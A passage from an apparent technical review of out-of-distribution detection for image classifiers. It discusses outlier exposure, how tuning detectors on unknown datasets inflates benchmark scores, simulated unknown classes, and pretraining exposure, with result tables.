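|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 8% | 96% |
| notMNIST letters | 50% | 95% |
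| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 98% |

The notMNIST result is weak evidence about new classes, because the stand-ins were letters too. Devanagari, a script used for Hindi, is a better test, and the gain on it was even larger. But its characters are still pen strokes on a plain background, like the stand-ins. When Dhamija and colleagues used CIFAR photographs as the stand-ins, the network got no better at signaling uncertainty on letters. They conclude that stand-ins should closely resemble the known classes.

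They then trained on CIFAR-10, with half of CIFAR-100's groups of classes as stand-ins. The unknown images came from the other half or from SVHN:

| Unknown images | Share of them accepted | Ordinary training | Extra background output | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of CIFAR-100 | 1% | 23% | 34% | 35% |
| Other half of CIFAR-100 | 10% | 51% | 60% | 59% |
| SVHN house numbers | 1% | 46% | 48% | 43% |
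| SVHN house numbers | 10% | 65% | 70% | 62% |

The last three columns again give the share of known images accepted with the right label. The entropic loss helped with unknown classes from the same source as the stand-ins but slightly hurt results on house numbers. The extra output helped with both, so the loss is part of the problem, not only the choice of stand-ins. Li and colleagues found a similar limit with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10. It improved detection for most datasets of new classes but not for MNIST, whose images look very different from photographs.

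A more diverse set of stand-ins may help a classifier detect unknown classes that don't resemble them. In *Outlier Exposure*, an SVHN classifier trained with web photographs as stand-ins could detect letters photographed in the street, although the photographs were not chosen for their resemblance to letters. But that classifier's average AUROC was already 98.0% before exposure, so there was little room for improvement. Using many stand-in classes doesn't guarantee success either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as stand-ins. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8% on other datasets, but FPR95 was still 69.2%.

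In *LORD*, Koch, Riess and Köhler directly measured how much of the benefit of training on stand-in classes carries over to new classes. They divided CIFAR-100 into 60 known classes, 20 stand-in classes and 20 unknown classes, and used the stand-ins to train several types of classifier. In the first test, the images to reject included new pictures of the stand-in classes. In the second, they came only from the unknown classes, and the gains were smaller. At a false positive rate of 1%, training on stand-ins improved a nearest-neighbour classifier in the first test but made it worse in the second. A neural network trained with the entropic loss improved in both.

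The right test depends on how the classifier will be used. Koch and colleagues give the example of face recognition at an airport, where people from the background data may well turn up again. A test for that use can legitimately include the stand-in classes. A smartphone that unlocks for its owner will mostly reject strangers who were not in any training set, so including the stand-in classes would make its result too optimistic.

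Similarly, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, trains one network on labelled images of the kind it must later reject. It treats the result as roughly the best that one could achieve with full knowledge of the unknown images, not as a realistic setting. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) enforces a strict separation. If the test uses near unknowns, the stand-ins come from the far group, and the reverse. (It also states that the original form of outlier exposure permits overlap with the test data, but the original paper requires the two to be disjoint.)

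Making stand-ins from known images avoids exposure altogether. Koch and colleagues averaged the features of two images from different known classes, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on each, to get a point that probably belongs to neither class. For one type of classifier, these mixtures worked at least as well as real stand-ins. They made the nearest-neighbour classifier worse at first, because a mixture of two classes can land in the middle of a third. After Koch and colleagues discarded mixtures close to the centre of any known class, the nearest-neighbour classifier's AUROC rose above the baseline by up to 3.4%.

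Training on stand-ins can also make a classifier less accurate on known classes. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. A user who needs correct labels for blurred or badly lit photos of cats could therefore lose more than they gain from better rejection.

### Tuning a detector on unknown images

A detector can be exposed to unknown images even if the classifier never was. Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour score or the cap that ReAct puts on feature values, and benchmarks such as OpenOOD supply unknown images for choosing these settings. Some researchers also use unknown images to fit the weights a detector uses to combine several scores. They normally test the combined score on other images from the same unknown dataset.

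Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that this check only rules out memorising individual images. A detector may still have learned to recognise the dataset. For example, if it has learned what the Textures collection looks like, it will do just as well on the half of Textures it wasn't fitted on, but this won't help it flag a photograph of an unfamiliar animal.

They compared two ways of fitting the same detector, always scoring it on the same images. In the usual test, they fitted it on half of an unknown dataset and scored it on the other half. In the stricter test, they fitted it on the other unknown datasets and never on the one used for scoring. They call the difference inflation:

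inflation = average over datasets of (AUROC in the usual test − AUROC in the stricter test)

They ran both tests on 11 ImageNet classifiers with five unknown datasets, and on six network designs trained on CIFAR-100 with six unknown datasets. The detectors ranged from one with nothing to adjust to large neural networks. Their starting point was a score that compares the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the spread of the distances to all classes. The table gives AUROC in percent:

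| What the researchers adjusted | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, stricter | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on the benchmark's validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, on the dataset used for scoring | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 measurements | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
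| Weights for all the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Weighting all the features improves on the score with nothing to adjust by 9.8 points on ImageNet in the usual test, but by only 2.5 points in the stricter test, where the dataset is new. On CIFAR-100, a gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1. The difference between the tests is even larger at a fixed threshold. FPR95 rises from 5% in the usual test to 35% in the stricter one on ImageNet, and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100.

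Adding parameters explains little of the gap between the usual test and the stricter one, although the gap looks like ordinary overfitting. Lee and Kang fed the same 13 measurements to networks with 13 to 540,000 parameters. As the networks grew, AUROC on ImageNet rose from 92.1% to 93.4% in the usual test and stayed near 90% in the stricter one.

Inflation depended more on whether the detector's input showed which known classes an image was close to. Lee and Kang gave the detector the distances from an image to every known class, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Both lists contain the same numbers, but only the fixed-order list shows which distance belongs to which class. With it, the detector could learn, say, that house numbers tend to lie near one particular class, which need not be true of other new classes. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.3 points with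 the fixed-order list and 3.1 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8 points. Inflation was larger with the fixed-order list for all 17 networks.

For detectors that use a weighted sum, geometry explains the effect. Let Δ be the displacement from the average known image to the average image of the unknown dataset, measured in units that account for the spread of the data. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other unknown datasets. Then:

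separation in the usual test − separation in the stricter test = ‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ)

Separation here means the distance between the average scores of known and unknown images, in standard deviations. Suppose ‖Δ‖ is 2 and θ is 60°. If the scores are normally distributed, the usual test gives a separation of 2 and an AUROC of 92%, while the stricter test gives a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 76%. If every unknown dataset lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and there would be no inflation. The formula assumes that known and unknown images have the same spread, but its predictions for the ImageNet classifiers had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

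Tuning a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset did not inflate results on average, so Lee and Kang consider this common practice sound. But the check was not entirely independent, because the validation dataset was also one of the test datasets in each benchmark. The constant also brought almost no benefit (a gain of 0.3 points on ImageNet and a loss of 0.1 on CIFAR-100), so there was little to inflate.

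More varied unknown data also reduced the inflation. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet, it fell from 13.7 points to 8.3 when Lee and Kang fitted the detector on four other datasets instead of one. Fitting on unknown images is therefore legitimate if the test uses a different dataset, and the 2.5 points that remained on ImageNet are a real improvement. Even the stricter test doesn't ensure that the classes are new, since CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, for example, both contain cats.

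### Simulating unknown classes with known ones

Known classes can also supply the images for tuning. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, repeatedly hold out some of them, much as in a split-class protocol:

1. Choose some known classes at random and set them aside as simulated unknowns.
2. Train a temporary network, with the same design as the real one, on the remaining classes.
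3. Repeat this with other random choices.
4. Search for the detector settings that best separate simulated unknowns from the other classes, on average over all the temporary networks.
5. Use those settings with the real network, which was trained on all the known classes.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers set aside one to five classes, making ten random draws for each number, and trained a temporary network for each of the 50 splits. They found the best settings for each number of classes separately, then chose among the five results using fresh samples from the same splits. If the ten single-class draws are independent, they include only six or seven of the ten classes on average.

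This procedure uses no truly unknown classes, so a test on other datasets remains fair. It instead assumes that settings chosen for a network with, say, seven classes also suit one with ten, and that real unknowns resemble the simulated ones.

Mondal and colleagues first compared tuning on simulated classes with two other methods that need no unknown classes, one using random noise and the other using known images altered to mislead the network. Simulated classes worked best with the two detectors that have the most settings, VRA with three and PLF with seven, both of which reshape the network's features before computing a score. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, simulated classes gave each of these detectors its highest AUROC on five of six unknown datasets. On CIFAR-100, PLF reached 85.6% when tuned on simulated classes, 84.7% on altered images and 82.5% on noise. For the nearest-neighbour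 score, the choice of tuning images changed AUROC on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 points.

The ImageNet results were more mixed. According to the paper's text, PLF with a ResNet-50 had the highest AUROC on all five unknown datasets, but the paper's table shows this for only three.

They also compared simulated classes with the real unknown images that OpenOOD supplies for tuning. The table gives AUROC in percent, first with the real images and then with simulated classes:

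| Detector | Settings | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 87.1 → 87.5 | 90.4 → 91.0 | 77.4 → 77.4 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| VRA | 3 | 88.9 → 87.4 | 92.1 → 91.6 | 77.8 → 75.3 | 94.9 → 91.9 |
| PLF | 7 | 89.7 → 86.8 | 92.7 → 90.6 | 76.8 → 78.1 | 95.3 → 91.9 |

Mondal and colleagues describe the two as generally comparable. That is accurate for ReAct but overstates the similarity for VRA and PLF, which lost about 3 points in several comparisons. Part of this loss may be due to inflated older figures, because OpenOOD's tuning images come from datasets that also appear in its tests. The simulated classes may also be too similar to the known ones to prepare a detector for far unknowns. With PLF on ImageNet, using the simulated classes improved detection of near unknowns but worsened detection of far ones.

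Lee and Kang set aside some CIFAR-100 classes to choose their single constant. The resulting score performed worse than the score without a constant, and the chosen value varied tenfold depending on which classes they set aside. A user who has no images from unknown classes may therefore do better with a detector that needs no tuning.

### Classes met in pretraining

Researchers pretrain many networks on a large image collection before training them on the known classes. Vaze and colleagues took their unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Their vision transformer had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so it had already learned labels for categories that the test treated as unseen. The web images and captions used to train models such as CLIP may include almost every common object.

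Exposure to a class doesn't always make it easier to reject. In the faulty benchmark from *Decodable but Not Detectable*, memos were wrongly counted as unknown even though they were a training class. Distance-based detectors treated them as familiar, but a linear classifier given labelled examples could separate them perfectly from the other documents. The paper checks 24 standard pairs of known and unknown datasets for similar mistakes by looking for near-perfect separation with labels and poor detection without them. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as unknown, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the two datasets.

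Pretraining on ImageNet-21K is different because the unknown classes had labels during pretraining. Researchers then removed those labels by replacing the network's last layer, but the features that separated trucks from automobiles may remain. Li and colleagues' network confused dogs with cats because it had never learned to separate them. A network pretrained on both would probably keep their features further apart.

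It is uncertain how much this exposure raises scores, and Vaze and colleagues don't estimate how much it helped their transformer. The four transformers in Krumpl and colleagues' study had no such exposure and scored no higher than ResNets, which is consistent with pretraining accounting for some of the high scores of other transformers.

Two of Lee and Kang's ImageNet classifiers are vision transformers of the same design, but one of them, SWAG, was first trained to predict the hashtags of Instagram pictures. With the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features, average AUROC was 88.4% without this pretraining and 91.3% with it. With the score that has nothing to tune, the averages were 88.5% and 91.7%. The gap of about 3 points does not isolate the effect of exposure, because pretraining on so many pictures also improves the features for known classes. Isolating that effect would require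 pretraining two identical networks on the same pictures, except that for one network, pictures of the unknown classes would be replaced with an equal number of others.

However, a model can fail to reject an unknown class even if its training data included that class. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested vision-language models whose web training data probably included many of the unknown classes of Fi-ImageNet-1k. When the score used only the names of the known classes, it couldn't draw on this exposure, and the models' average FPR95 was about 80%. The FPR95 became low only when the researchers supplied the correct names of the unknown classes.

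Some methods use a language model to name possible unknown classes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called ODPC, which generates classes related to the known ones and uses them during training as stand-ins for unknown classes. Another, EOE, uses a language model's knowledge but no images of unknown classes. Using a language model this way is legitimate if it receives only information that a user would have, such as the list of known classes. If researchers revise the prompt after looking at the test classes, they are tuning the method on the test.

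### Unknown as "not on the label list"

One reply to these concerns is that pretraining doesn't matter, because "unknown" only means that a class is missing from the list of labels. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this view in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*. They extract features from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, and define unknown images relative to a chosen reference set instead of the model's training data. In their main experiments, CIFAR-10 photographs count as unknown when the reference set is images of house numbers, even though the diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10.

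Koch and colleagues face the same question, since the network that supplied their features was pretrained on ImageNet and had, as they acknowledge, already seen all the CIFAR-100 classes. They give three reasons for still calling their test open-set:

- ImageNet pictures have a very different resolution.
- Networks tend to forget earlier training when they are trained on something new.
- The classifier that uses the features never had access to ImageNet.

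The first reason doesn't make the classes new, since a small picture of a bus still shows a bus. The second could be true, but checking it would require measuring how much the network forgot. The third is correct and amounts to the label-list definition, because it concerns what the final classifier learned to label rather than what shaped its features.

This definition is right for many users. Someone with a classifier for five kinds of object wants it to reject a truck, and doesn't care whether an earlier stage of training included trucks. If the user will deploy the same pretrained network, its earlier training is part of the system and belongs in the test. Comparing detection methods is then fair as long as they all start from the same network.

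Defining unknown classes only by their absence from the label list weakens the claim that the test can support. Under a stricter definition, an unknown class must also be missing from the labelled images used in pretraining, so a high score shows that the network responds differently to something it has not learned about. If only the label list matters, a high score shows that the system can detect when none of its labels fits, which it may do because it recognises the object. If a network has already learned to represent trucks and only lacks a label for them, its rejection of a truck is not good evidence of epistemic uncertainty.

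The two claims also lead to different predictions about classes that pretraining didn't cover, such as a newly discovered species or a product launched after the pictures were collected. A network that rejects trucks because it learned about them in pretraining may not have that advantage with these classes. Researchers could test this by reporting results separately for unknown classes that do and don't appear in the pretraining data. They can check the list of labels for ImageNet-21K, but for web pictures they would have to search the captions, which can leave out objects that appear in the pictures.
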